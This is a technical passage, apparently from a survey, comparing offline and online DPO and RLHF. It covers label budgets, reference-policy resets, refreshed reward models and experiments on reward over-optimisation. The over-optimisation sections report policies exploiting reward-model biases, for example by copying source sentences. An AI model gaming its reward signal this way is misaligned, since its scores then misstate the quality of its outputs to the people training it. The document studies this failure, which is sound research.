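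The scores below average each policy's win rates against the SFT model and against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | New responses | Source of the training signal | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | Gold labels | 63.3% |
| DP3O | No | Gold labels and the reward model's probabilities | 68.0% |
| Online DPO in three rounds | Yes | Policy's implicit reward | 66.8% |
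| Online DPO in three rounds | Yes | Reward model | 72.7% |

The separate reward model raised the win rate by 4.7 points without any new responses. New responses scored with the policy's implicit reward added 3.5 points, and new responses scored with the reward model added 9.4. The reward model and the new responses therefore both contribute, but the reward model accounts for more of the gain. After its first round, the online arm with the reward model had a win rate of only 41.2%, far below offline DPO's final score, and it did not overtake offline DPO until the third round.

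DP3O can help because individual labels are noisy. If 70% of annotators would prefer A to B, a single label has a 30% chance of being wrong, and DPO trains on it as if it were certain. A reward model that has learned from many similar pairs might output 0.7, which is a better target than a label of 0 or 1. The improvement comes from combining evidence already in the dataset, so it doesn't violate the data processing inequality.

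DPO also seems to memorise noise more readily than a reward model does. Zhang and colleagues randomised the labels in HH-RLHF and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on them for three passes. With DPO, its training loss fell almost to zero while its loss on correctly labelled pairs rose. As a reward model, its loss stayed near the level expected from guessing. They attribute the difference to the output layers. The reward model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters and produces one number per response, while the policy's has about 103 million and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A reward model of that size could probably memorise random labels too if trained for long enough, so the result shows a tendency under these settings rather than a hard limit.

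The simulated annotator is another reason for caution. It is a reward model whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so Zhang and colleagues' learned reward model has exactly the right form. In a separate test, they treated a language model's judgements as the truth, and the learned reward model still predicted 82% of them, though real annotators may be less consistent.

### Training on what the policy writes now

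New responses still helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiment when the policy had to judge them itself. Tang and colleagues had already looked for the reason in 2024, using four datasets of summaries and conversations. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for the annotators and used it to relabel each dataset. In the offline arm, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these labels. In the online arm, they used the same labels to train a preference model of the same size as the policy, which then judged pairs that the policy generated. Both arms used the IPO loss.

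The arms were compared at equal KL divergence from the SFT policy, so that neither could win simply by moving further from it. The online arm generally had the higher win rate at any given divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The offline arm had the advantage of more tuning, since its results included three learning rates, three penalty strengths and two training lengths, while the online arm used a single configuration.

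This makes drift alone an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out poor coverage, because two policies can be equally far from the reference and still differ in which responses they have made more likely. In the three-response example, the policy (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) has a KL divergence of 0.05 from the reference. The policy (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) has moved nearly as far, with a KL divergence of 0.04, but hasn't learned to prefer A to B.

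Tang and colleagues tested whether the online arm won because its pairs covered a wider range of responses. Their control trained on the same pairs in shuffled order. On three datasets, the shuffled pairs gave little improvement over the original offline data. On the fourth, from Chatbot Arena, they came close to the online result. A little shuffling did no harm, so the pairs don't have to come from exactly the current policy, but performance fell with heavier shuffling.

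Training offline on better responses wasn't enough either. Tang and colleagues used the final online policies, which had high win rates, to generate a new offline dataset, with labels from the simulated annotator. A policy trained offline on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. Pairs with one response from the SFT policy and one from an early online policy worked better than pairs from an early and a late online policy. Offline training seems to need at least one response that the starting policy might plausibly produce. If both are unlikely, learning which is better may do little to change the policy's output.

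How well the shuffled data works depends on the loss function. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the better response in each pair, the shuffled data did about as well as online training. That loss raises the probability of a good response wherever it comes from, whereas IPO and DPO only raise the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The preferred responses in the original dataset became less likely in every arm, most of all in the offline one. Larger policies also made better use of the shuffled data on two of the three tasks where the results were clear, although they closed the gap between offline and online training more slowly.

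Tang and colleagues also tested the policies as classifiers, by checking which of two responses each policy had made relatively more likely. The offline policies picked the preferred response in the original dataset 60% to 70% of the time. The online policies did so slightly less than half the time, yet they produced better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little connection with win rate, so how well a policy fits the old pairs is a poor guide to the quality of its responses.

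The preference model judged responses more accurately than either kind of policy, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' findings. It could also take both responses as input together, which may have helped. Its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the labelled responses, which probably contributed to the eventual decline in that policy's win rate.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* measures how recent the training responses need to be. A copy of the policy generates these responses and receives the policy's latest weights after a set number of updates. Every arm uses the same source of judgements. The AlpacaEval scores below come from a GPT-4 judge and the Arena-Hard scores from GPT-4o.

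| Updates between refreshes of the copy | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| 5 | Not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| 1 (fully online) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

In maths, refreshing the copy every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. In chat, refreshing it every 5 or 10 updates kept most of the gain on AlpacaEval, but refreshing it every 10 lost more than half of the gain on Arena-Hard. Training therefore needs fairly recent responses, and how recent depends on the task.

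Repetition may explain part of the large gap in chat. Those runs used 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 updates, with every prompt covered once per 32 updates. Over a full run, the offline arm would have gone through the same responses about 47 times, while the online arms generated new ones on each pass. In maths, where the arms drew on more than 250,000 problems, the gap was only about 5 points. An offline arm with several sets of responses from the starting model would separate the benefit of recent responses from the benefit of more responses.

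### When each explanation applies

Poor coverage matters most when the labelled responses differ from what the policy tends to write, and when the KL penalty is strong enough to keep the policy near responses the reward model can judge. A developer can test for poor coverage by training with offline DPO plus a KL penalty computed on sampled responses, as HyPO does. If that closes most of the gap, drift was probably the main problem. The test needs no reward model or extra training labels.

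A separate reward model should help most when labels are few or noisy but still contain a usable pattern. Zhang and colleagues randomly reversed some of the simulated annotator's choices to test how much noise the reward model could tolerate.

| Choices reversed | Offline DPO | DP3O | Online DPO with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
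| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 30% of the labels reversed, the reward model still helped, but its probabilities on the original pairs were now more useful than its hard judgements of new pairs. With 45% reversed, the labels were nearly random, and online DPO ended up much worse than the SFT model it started from. Offline DPO could stay near its starting point, while online DPO kept generating new pairs that the unreliable reward model then labelled. Before starting an online run, it is therefore worth comparing the reward model with DPO's implicit reward on held-out gold labels.

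Recent responses matter most when training moves the policy far from its starting point. They may add little if the offline pairs already come from the starting policy and a good reward model has labelled them. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) compared offline and online DPO in that situation. Both methods trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, with judgements from an existing reward model. On Danish tests of knowledge, reading and language use, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more.

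Zhang, Basirat and Elliott suggest that the online policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases, because each update changed the responses that the reward model scored next. The experiment's design allows other explanations. For each prompt, the offline arm chose its pair from 64 responses and the online arm from 16. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 is 1.8 above, so the offline arm probably had better preferred responses. The tests also measure abilities that the reward model doesn't score directly. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, by contrast, the large online gains came from chat benchmarks that reward the same kind of quality as that paper's reward model. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call their result suggestive, since it covers one language and one online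 method.

Another of their experiments supports using the policy's own responses, even in offline training. When they trained EuroLLM-9B on responses from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model, the gains mostly shrank or disappeared. They attribute this to the source of the responses rather than their quality, but aya-3B is also the weaker model, so lower quality could explain the result too. Tang and colleagues' test with pairs from a strong policy makes the source a more plausible explanation, because offline training still gained very little when the responses were good.

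## Online DPO with new labels on the policy's own outputs

Online DPO with gold labels reserves part of the label budget for the policy's later responses, which labels collected in advance may not cover. *SAIL* (2026) points out that image generators also move away from preference data collected in advance.

A developer who splits the budget into rounds works as follows:

1. People label $n_0$ pairs of responses from the reference policy, and the policy trains on them with the DPO loss.
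2. The current policy writes two responses to each of $m$ prompts.
3. People pick the better response in each pair.
4. The policy makes $E$ passes over the $m$ new pairs.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for $R$ rounds, until the training labels, $n_0 + Rm$, run out.

*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats offline and online training as two ends of one scale. Training is offline DPO when all the labels arrive in a single phase beforehand, and fully on-policy when new labels arrive before every update. Most projects with human annotators would fall somewhere in between.

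Newer pairs help because the DPO gradient gives little weight to pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin. That weight, $1 - \sigma(\text{margin})$, is 0.5 at the start of training and about 0.05 once the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's. Suppose early labels have trained the policy to mention the unpaid deposit in its summaries of the landlord dispute. Another label on a pair that differs only in whether the deposit is mentioned will hardly change the policy. Two new summaries would probably both mention the deposit and differ in something else, such as accuracy, so a label on them can still change the policy.

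### Rounds, passes and old pairs

With $N$ labels, $E$ passes and $b$ pairs per update, training takes $EN/b$ updates. The table applies this formula to the 3,600 labels that the online arm collects during training in the 6,000-label design, with two passes and at most 40 pairs per update. The last column shows the maximum number of updates between when the policy generates a pair and when it last trains on that pair.

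| Rounds | Labels per round | Pairs per update | Total updates | Greatest age of a pair, in updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 40 | 180 | 179 |
| 6 | 600 | 40 | 180 | 29 |
| 90 | 40 | 40 | 180 | 1 |
| 900 | 4 | 4 | 1,800 | 1 |

Going from 6 rounds to 90 makes the labels fresher without making the gradients noisier, but annotators have to respond 90 times. Going from 90 to 900 mostly adds noise. Gradient noise shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs averaged, so a gradient from 4 pairs is about 3.2 times as noisy as one from 40.

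Gold labels therefore allow few updates unless training repeats pairs or uses very small batches. On Word Collector, Singhal and colleagues got a reward of 12.1 with one pass over each batch, 14.9 with two, and 16.2 with four, which was the best result. In their chat experiments, two passes worked better than four. The best number of passes depends on the task, so a fair comparison tunes it equally for the online and offline arms.

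Another way to get more updates is to mix old pairs into each new batch. The DPO loss allows this because it doesn't depend on how the responses were generated, an advantage that *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* points out. Singhal and colleagues tried this on Word Collector with two or four old pairs for every new one.

| Old pairs per new pair | Drawn from | Reward |
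|---|---|---|
| 0 (four passes) | – | 16.2 |
| 2 | Last 128 pairs | 14.5 |
| 2 | Last 512 pairs | 12.1 |
| 4 | Last 128 pairs | 11.2 |

None of these runs matched four passes over new pairs alone. The older pool also did worse than the recent one, which fits the earlier finding that heavily shuffled online data loses much of its value. These runs covered only one task with a very small policy, though, and replay might work better where the policy changes more slowly.

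The share of labels used at the start also affects the comparison, because a large initial batch makes the online arm more like the offline one. In the D2PO experiments, the initial 1,600 labels were 62% of the total on Unique Nouns and 29% on Word Collector. Two studies with different shares can therefore report different gains from online labelling even if new labels are equally useful in both.

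### Resetting the reference policy

At the start of each round, a developer can keep the SFT model as the reference policy or replace it with the current policy. Replacing it weakens the KL penalty. If every round reached the best policy for its own objective, then after $R$ rounds the result would be

$$\pi_R(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is what a single round would give with $\beta$ divided by $R$. In the two-response example from the first section, one round at $\beta = 1$ raises the probability of the better response from 20% to 40%. With resets, it would reach 65% after two rounds and 99% after six. Real rounds stop well short of the optimum, so the effect is smaller in practice, but an online arm with resets can still beat an offline arm simply because it is freer to move. Running offline DPO with several lower values of $\beta$ would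 test for this.

Xu, Li and colleagues argue for resetting the reference policy. Their method, also called BPO, always uses the policy that generated the current pairs as the reference. When new labels arrive before every update, the policy and its reference are identical at each step, so every pair has a weight of 0.5 and nothing in the loss pulls the policy back towards the SFT model.

This may be why frequent resets made training unstable. Xu, Li and colleagues trained with LoRA, which leaves the model's weights fixed and learns a small set of additional ones. With a single set, performance soon collapsed, even when the reference was a moving average of the policy. Training five sets together and merging them prevented the collapse.

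One experiment tested whether BPO simply benefits from a better reference policy by giving ordinary online DPO a fixed reference that had already been trained to a high standard. Online DPO still did worse than BPO, so the quality of the reference is unlikely to explain the difference. However, every method used $\beta = 0.1$, so the weaker penalty is still a possible explanation.

### Offline and online DPO at equal budgets

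Singhal and colleagues compared offline DPO with online DPO that used gold labels. They gave both methods the same number of labels on each task, between 2,600 and 5,600, and averaged the results over three runs. Offline DPO did much worse. On Word Collector, it reached a reward of only 6.9 even with 50,000 labels, while online DPO reached 16.2 with 5,600.

The number of updates differed. Online DPO made four passes over its 4,000 new labels, so it trained on 16,000 pairs after the warm start, counting repeats. Longer training can't explain the whole gap, because a single pass over those labels gave 12.1, still far above offline DPO with 50,000 labels.

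The source of the responses is a more serious difference. For Word Collector and Unique Nouns, the initial pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of other models' answers. OPT-125M would rarely generate such answers, which probably weakened offline DPO. Contrastive Distillation is a fairer test because its initial pairs came from OPT-125M.

The *BPO* experiments avoid this problem because the SFT policy generated all the offline pairs. Each arm trained Gemma 2B on about 10,000 pairs per task. A reward model labeled the pairs in place of human annotators and also judged the results. The table shows win rates against the datasets' reference responses, averaged over three seeds.

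| Method | Reference policy | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 38.8% | 66.2% | 51.2% |
| Offline DPO | SFT model | 72.0% | 82.2% | 77.5% |
| Online DPO, new labels at every update | SFT model | 77.2% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| BPO, new labels at every update | Current policy | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.7% |

The two DPO rows give the cleanest comparison because they share the same loss, reference policy and number of labels. Online labelling added 5.2, 8.4 and 19.4 points. It also helped with two other losses, IPO and SLiC. Resetting the reference at every update added another 12.3 points on summaries but only 0.8 on harmlessness, where there was little room left to improve.

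*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* compared offline and online training outside language, by fine-tuning Boltz-2, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The target was the protein calmodulin, and the oracle scored each predicted structure from 0 to 1 by its similarity to calmodulin's known structure. The offline arm generated and scored all its structures at once, then trained to convergence. The online arm divided its oracle calls equally among training epochs and generated new structures for each epoch.

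At 100 calls, online and offline DPO scored about the same. At 1,000 calls, online DPO had a mean score of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Offline DPO scored lower despite using more computing time, as a run with 1,000 calls took almost 22 hours, compared with an hour and a half for online DPO. It also did worse than generating structures with the original model and keeping the best tenth, which involved no training and gave a mean of about 0.60.

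Unlike a human labeler, the oracle always gives the same structure the same score and has access to the right answer. Each call scores a single structure, whereas a preference label compares two. After 1,000 calls, pairing each structure above the median with each one below it would give 250,000 possible pairs. The model was trained and tested on a single protein, which is like training a language model on one prompt. The online arm reset its reference policy at the start of every epoch and the other arms never did, so some of the online arm's advantage may come from a weaker KL penalty.

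These experiments all favour online labelling, and the fixed-reference result in *BPO* shows that a gain doesn't require resetting the reference model. But none of them used human annotators to compare the two arms. In each, the same scorer supplied the labels and measured the result, so the policy had to learn one perfectly consistent set of preferences, whereas human annotators disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves.

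### An early comparison with human labels

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used labels from people, but they trained GPT-2 (774 million parameters) using PPO and a reward model rather than DPO. In the offline arm, people judged only the original model's outputs. In the online arm, people judged the policy's outputs throughout training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. For each label, people chose the best of four responses, which gives more information than a choice between two.

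| Task | Labels per arm | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |
| Positive, happy story continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Vividly descriptive story continuations | 5,000 | 52% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit summaries, but its table of human evaluations gives 64%.)

Online labelling helped with summaries but made no clear difference on the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may need very little data. Performance on them was similar with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels, so better labels could improve it very little.

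The summary results are less certain than the number of judgements suggests. Each comparison covered 1,024 articles with three judges per article, but training runs varied considerably, and repeating them with human annotators was expensive. On Reddit summaries, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. If doubling the labels can appear to make a policy worse, chance could also explain much of a 64% win rate. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the online arm's lead on an automatic measure of summary quality might be largely noise.

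### Why online AI feedback doesn't settle the question

Guo and colleagues report a much larger advantage for online DPO. Human judges preferred online DPO's summaries 64% of the time and offline DPO's 8% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. But the two methods were trained on different numbers of labels, from different annotators.

The offline arm used a fixed set of human labels, whose size the paper doesn't state. The online arm got its labels from PaLM 2-L, a large language model, at 128 per update. Its win rate passed that of offline DPO after about 4,000 updates, or 512,000 labels, and training continued to about 12,000 updates, or 1.5 million labels. The experiment wasn't designed to give the two arms equal label budgets, whether the count includes only human labels, of which the online arm used none, or the language model's labels as well.

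The choice of annotator could also reverse the result. Guo and colleagues repeated the online runs with smaller versions of PaLM 2 as annotators and kept PaLM 2-XS, the smallest version, as the policy. Another language model, Gemini Pro, judged the summaries.

| Annotator for online DPO | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 36% |
| PaLM 2-S | 47% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82% |

Online DPO did worse than offline DPO when the annotator was the same size as the policy. The experiment shows that plentiful labels from a strong language model can be better than a fixed set of human labels. Measuring what a fixed number of human labels can achieve would require the same people to label responses in both the online and offline arms.

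### Dividing a budget across rounds

Much of the benefit may come from the first extra round of labelling. Xu, Li and colleagues varied the number of labelling phases in BPO while keeping the total number of labels constant. Adding a second phase raised the win rate from 72.0% to 80.2% on summaries and from 82.2% to 89.1% on helpfulness. Those increases are about half of the gain from labelling at every update for summaries and three-fifths for helpfulness.

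The second phase also reset the reference policy, so the new labels may not explain all of the improvement. On summaries, two phases with a reset beat online DPO with new labels at every update and a fixed reference, which scored 77.2%. The reset probably helped, since two rounds of labeling would otherwise seem unlikely to beat hundreds. Running two rounds with the SFT model as the reference throughout would separate the two effects.

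Rounds don't have to be the same size. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, divided a label budget over three rounds in different ways. They started from a Llama 3 8B model already trained with SFT and offline DPO, and kept the SFT model as the reference throughout. PairRM, an existing reward model, supplied the labels. The scores are win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval.

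| Prompts in each round | Judged by PairRM | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000 in every round | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

Yang and colleagues recommend collecting more of the labels in early rounds, since a policy that is better after the first round produces better responses for people to label in the next. The evidence for this is weak. The scores have no error bars, and the two judges disagree about whether a decreasing schedule beats a constant one, though both rank the increasing schedule last. All three schedules also used pairs that were hard for the policy to rank, and the result might differ for random pairs. In a separate test with random pairs, the policy improved for the first one or two rounds and got worse in the third, so adding rounds doesn't always help.

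Ziegler and colleagues also collected more labels early. Their target after $n$ of $n_{\max}$ training episodes was

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{n_{\max}}\right)^2\right],$$

where $N_0$ is the number of initial labels and $N$ the total. Halfway through training, annotators had supplied three-quarters of the labels left after the initial batch. They didn't compare this schedule with an even one.

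### Practical costs

If a comparison takes four minutes, including reading the source text, 600 labels take 40 hours of work, which a team of ten can finish in four hours. But the policy can't continue until the labels arrive, and the annotators have nothing to do while it trains. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for the annotators and paused training whenever labels fell behind schedule. That queue was small relative to their 60,000 labels, but in a project with 600 labels per round it would hold more than a full round of work, and many labels would arrive too late to be on-policy.

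Quality control is also harder. By the time Ziegler and colleagues identified a careless annotator, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. The annotators also strongly favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because copied text is easy to check for accuracy. The researchers didn't catch this during training, and the final policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. A developer using offline DPO can delete bad labels and train again, but in online DPO, bad labels from the second round have already influenced the responses that people judged in every later round.

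They concluded that collecting labels in large batches was the best compromise, since each batch leaves time for checking and the software is simpler. However, *RLHF Workflow* describes online human feedback as usually infeasible for open-source projects with limited resources, and replaces annotators with preference models trained on public datasets.

Instructions to annotators can change during a project. Guo and colleagues used a language model as the annotator, so they could change its instructions by editing a prompt. When they asked it to favour shorter answers, the policy's average response fell from about 120 tokens to 90, and to 40 when they asked for very short ones. With human labels, a new instruction makes the old labels unreliable, which can favour the online arm. If the instructions change halfway through the 6,000-label design, 3,000 of its 4,800 training labels follow the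 old version, and the remaining 1,800 can still be used to correct the policy. An offline arm has already used all 4,800 by then. Staffing changes cause a similar problem. Yang and colleagues note that labels may be inconsistent if different people work on different batches.

Online labels may also be less useful for training the next model, because they compare responses that one policy generated at one stage of its training. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large gave much lower probabilities to PaLM 2-S's summaries than to its own, so labels on one model's outputs can cover text that another model would rarely produce. Offline labels have the same weakness if the responses come from a single reference policy. But a new SFT model may resemble the old SFT model more than a policy that has been through several rounds of preference training. A developer who expects to reuse the labels could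 test this by running offline DPO on the new model twice, once with the old project's initial pairs and once with an equal number from its last rounds.

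## Updating the reward model during training

New gold labels on the policy's outputs can train both the policy and a reward model, which can then label many more pairs. A static reward model never receives these labels, and its judgements tend to get worse as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their labels at the beginning of training. These early labels captured only part of what people wanted, so on the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

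Singhal and colleagues fitted a static reward model to 50,000 labels, used it for online DPO, and measured how often it agreed with the gold reward on pairs from the current policy. Agreement fell on most of their synthetic tasks, especially Word Collector and Math Expressions, and at some points it was about 50%, no better than guessing. Online DPO with the static reward model still beat offline DPO on all four tasks, so the reward model's labels probably helped before they became unreliable.

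Some of the fall in accuracy may be because the pairs get harder to judge. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the final preference model was 74% accurate on pairs from early models, 70% on pairs from models that used an early preference model to filter their responses, and 67% on pairs from later policies. It had trained on all three kinds of data, so unfamiliar responses can't fully explain the difference. Testing a static and a refreshed reward model on the same pairs prevents differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison.

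### Why more labels on old responses may not help

Suppose the reference policy's summaries of the landlord dispute run from 20 to 60 words, and annotators usually prefer the longer ones because they include more facts. The reward model may learn that longer is better. Once the policy writes 200-word summaries, that rule no longer holds, but none of the labels show this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example of this failure. The researchers had seen trained policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

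More labels on the reference policy's responses might not correct the rule. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why. Let $\phi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reward-model parameters that best fit people's preferences on the reference policy's responses, and $\phi_{\text{now}}$ those that best fit them on the current policy's. By definition,

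$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{now}}(\phi_{\text{ref}}) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\text{now}}(\phi_{\text{now}}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{now}}$ is the average reward-model loss on the current policy's pairs. If the network can represent the true reward exactly, the same parameters can fit both sets of responses, and enough labels will find them. If it can't, extra labels on old responses only give a more precise estimate of $\phi_{\text{ref}}$, and the gap can remain even with unlimited labels.

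Ackermann and colleagues' remedy uses the existing labels again. They refit the reward model several times during training and give each labelled pair the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy. If the policy has become three times as likely to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the other, the pair counts 1.5 times. Pairs that resemble the policy's current output therefore have more influence on the reward model. The method needs no new labels, and Ackermann and colleagues report that it did significantly better than standard PPO and DPO on summaries and chat.

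The weights can become extreme for long responses. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 130 times as likely, so a few pairs could dominate the fit. Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces this risk but makes the correction less exact. Weighting also can't help much with responses that the reference policy almost never generates, because the dataset will contain few or no similar responses.

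Reweighting the old labels is a useful control for experiments with refreshed reward models. If it recovers most of the gain from a refresh, the new labels were less important than they seemed.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation begins when the learned reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues measured it with a setup that many later studies adopted. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs and provide the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and used the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, called the proxy, and tracked the policy's gold reward.

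With PPO, the gold reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_R \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_R$ are constants fitted to the results. (This $\beta_R$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient $\beta$.) The curve rises to a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta_R - 1}$ and then falls. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta_R = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 1.79, when the KL divergence is about 20. By a divergence of 100 it has dropped to 0.79, and beyond about 148 the policy is worse than when it started.

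Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta_R$, so their gold reward began to fall later. In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not replace a better proxy. Policies at the same KL divergence had about the same gold reward with or without the penalty, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the PPO settings.

In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained on mathematics with a static reward model fell from 58% to below 52% accuracy on a set of test problems around step 120, as its training reward jumped to nearly 1. With a reward model updated alongside the policy, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. These tasks have checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many human labels such updates would require.

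Developers can check for over-optimisation even without a simulated gold source. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers at Anthropic split their labels in half and fitted a preference model to each half. They trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. The scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, then the model used for training began to give higher scores than the other. The check may miss errors that the two models share, and shared errors are likely when both models learned from the same kinds of response.

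A larger static dataset delays over-optimisation, but with diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fitted proxy reward models to between 600 and 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They used each proxy to select or reweight responses from a fixed policy, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels. Increasing $M$ from 20,000 to 200,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 11%.

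All of those labels were on the fixed policy's responses, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. So their result doesn't limit what refreshed reward models can achieve. It suggests that after the first tens of thousands of labels, a developer would lose little by using the next ones on something other than the reference policy's responses.

### Refreshing in rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early version of this practice. About once a week, the researchers trained the best policy they could, collected comparisons of its responses, added them to the existing data, and trained new preference models and policies. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so they showed annotators responses from several versions of the policy at once.

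A controlled experiment also compared two 52-billion-parameter policies, each trained using about 44,000 preference labels. One run used only labels on responses from early models. The other divided its labels equally among responses from early models, models that filtered their responses, and policies from the weekly rounds. Annotators clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

The two training sets were the same size, but the mixed set took more labels to produce. The policies that wrote its later responses had learned from preference labels, many of which aren't in the mixture, and a developer starting from nothing would have to pay for those too. The experiment shows that 44,000 labels make a better training set when some are for responses from later policies, but it doesn't show a gain at equal total cost.

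Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. Suppose each of $k$ rounds covers a distance of $d/k$, and the reward model in every round follows the same curve from its beginning. The total gold reward is then

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_R \log d + \beta_R \log k),$$

so the rounds add $\beta_R\, d \log k$. In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the gold reward at a KL divergence of 100 from 0.79 to 6.33. The formula also implies that four rounds would make the highest achievable reward four times as large, and a thousand rounds would make it a thousand times as large. Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds.

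In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared several ways of carrying information from one round of RLHF to the next, over four rounds. In each round, they collected labels for 1,000 prompts and then trained a policy with 6,000 PPO steps and a very small KL penalty. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold source 7 billion. They ran almost every version with eight random seeds.

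| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | Latest round only; a sample from all rounds; all rounds together | All rounds together worked best |
| Reward used for training | Latest reward model; several ways of combining it with earlier ones | Little difference with 70M reward models; some combinations improved with 160M ones |
| Starting point for the policy | SFT model; previous policy; a mixture of the previous policy and its own starting point | The SFT model was the most reliable |

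After the first round, the gold reward became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, the versions that restarted from the SFT model kept it positive even at high divergence. Continuing from the previous policy worked much worse. A policy that had over-optimised in one round usually failed to recover in the next, even with an updated reward model, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth round.

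The gains became smaller after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. This contradicts the steady growth in Gao and colleagues' formula.

Each round also added labels, so the fourth-round policy had used four times as many as the first. A comparison at equal budgets would need a static reward model trained on 4,000 labels for the SFT model's responses, which Wolf and colleagues didn't train. One of their versions comes closer to separating the effect of more labels from the effect of labelling a newer policy's responses. It fitted each reward model only to the latest 1,000 labels, and it still did much better in the fourth round than in the first. So labels on a later policy's responses were more useful, although obtaining that policy had taken 3,000 other labels.

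The first round's reward model may have too few labels to be useful. Gao and colleagues found that their proxy reward models were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 labels, and that four passes over the same data were no better than one. The threshold probably depends on the task and the network, since Wolf and colleagues got a useful first round from 1,000 labels. A developer can test the first reward model on held-out gold labels before training a policy against it.

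### How D2PO uses each label

D2PO refreshes the reward model much more often. After the 1,600 initial labels have trained a reward model and a policy, training proceeds as follows:

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. The reward model marks the one with the higher score as preferred, and the policy takes a DPO step on this silver label.
3. After a set number of pairs, the gold source labels a few of them, usually those with the closest scores.
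4. The reward model takes a training step on each new gold label, and the policy takes a DPO step on the same label.
5. The remaining candidates are no longer eligible for gold labels, and the process repeats until the budget runs out.

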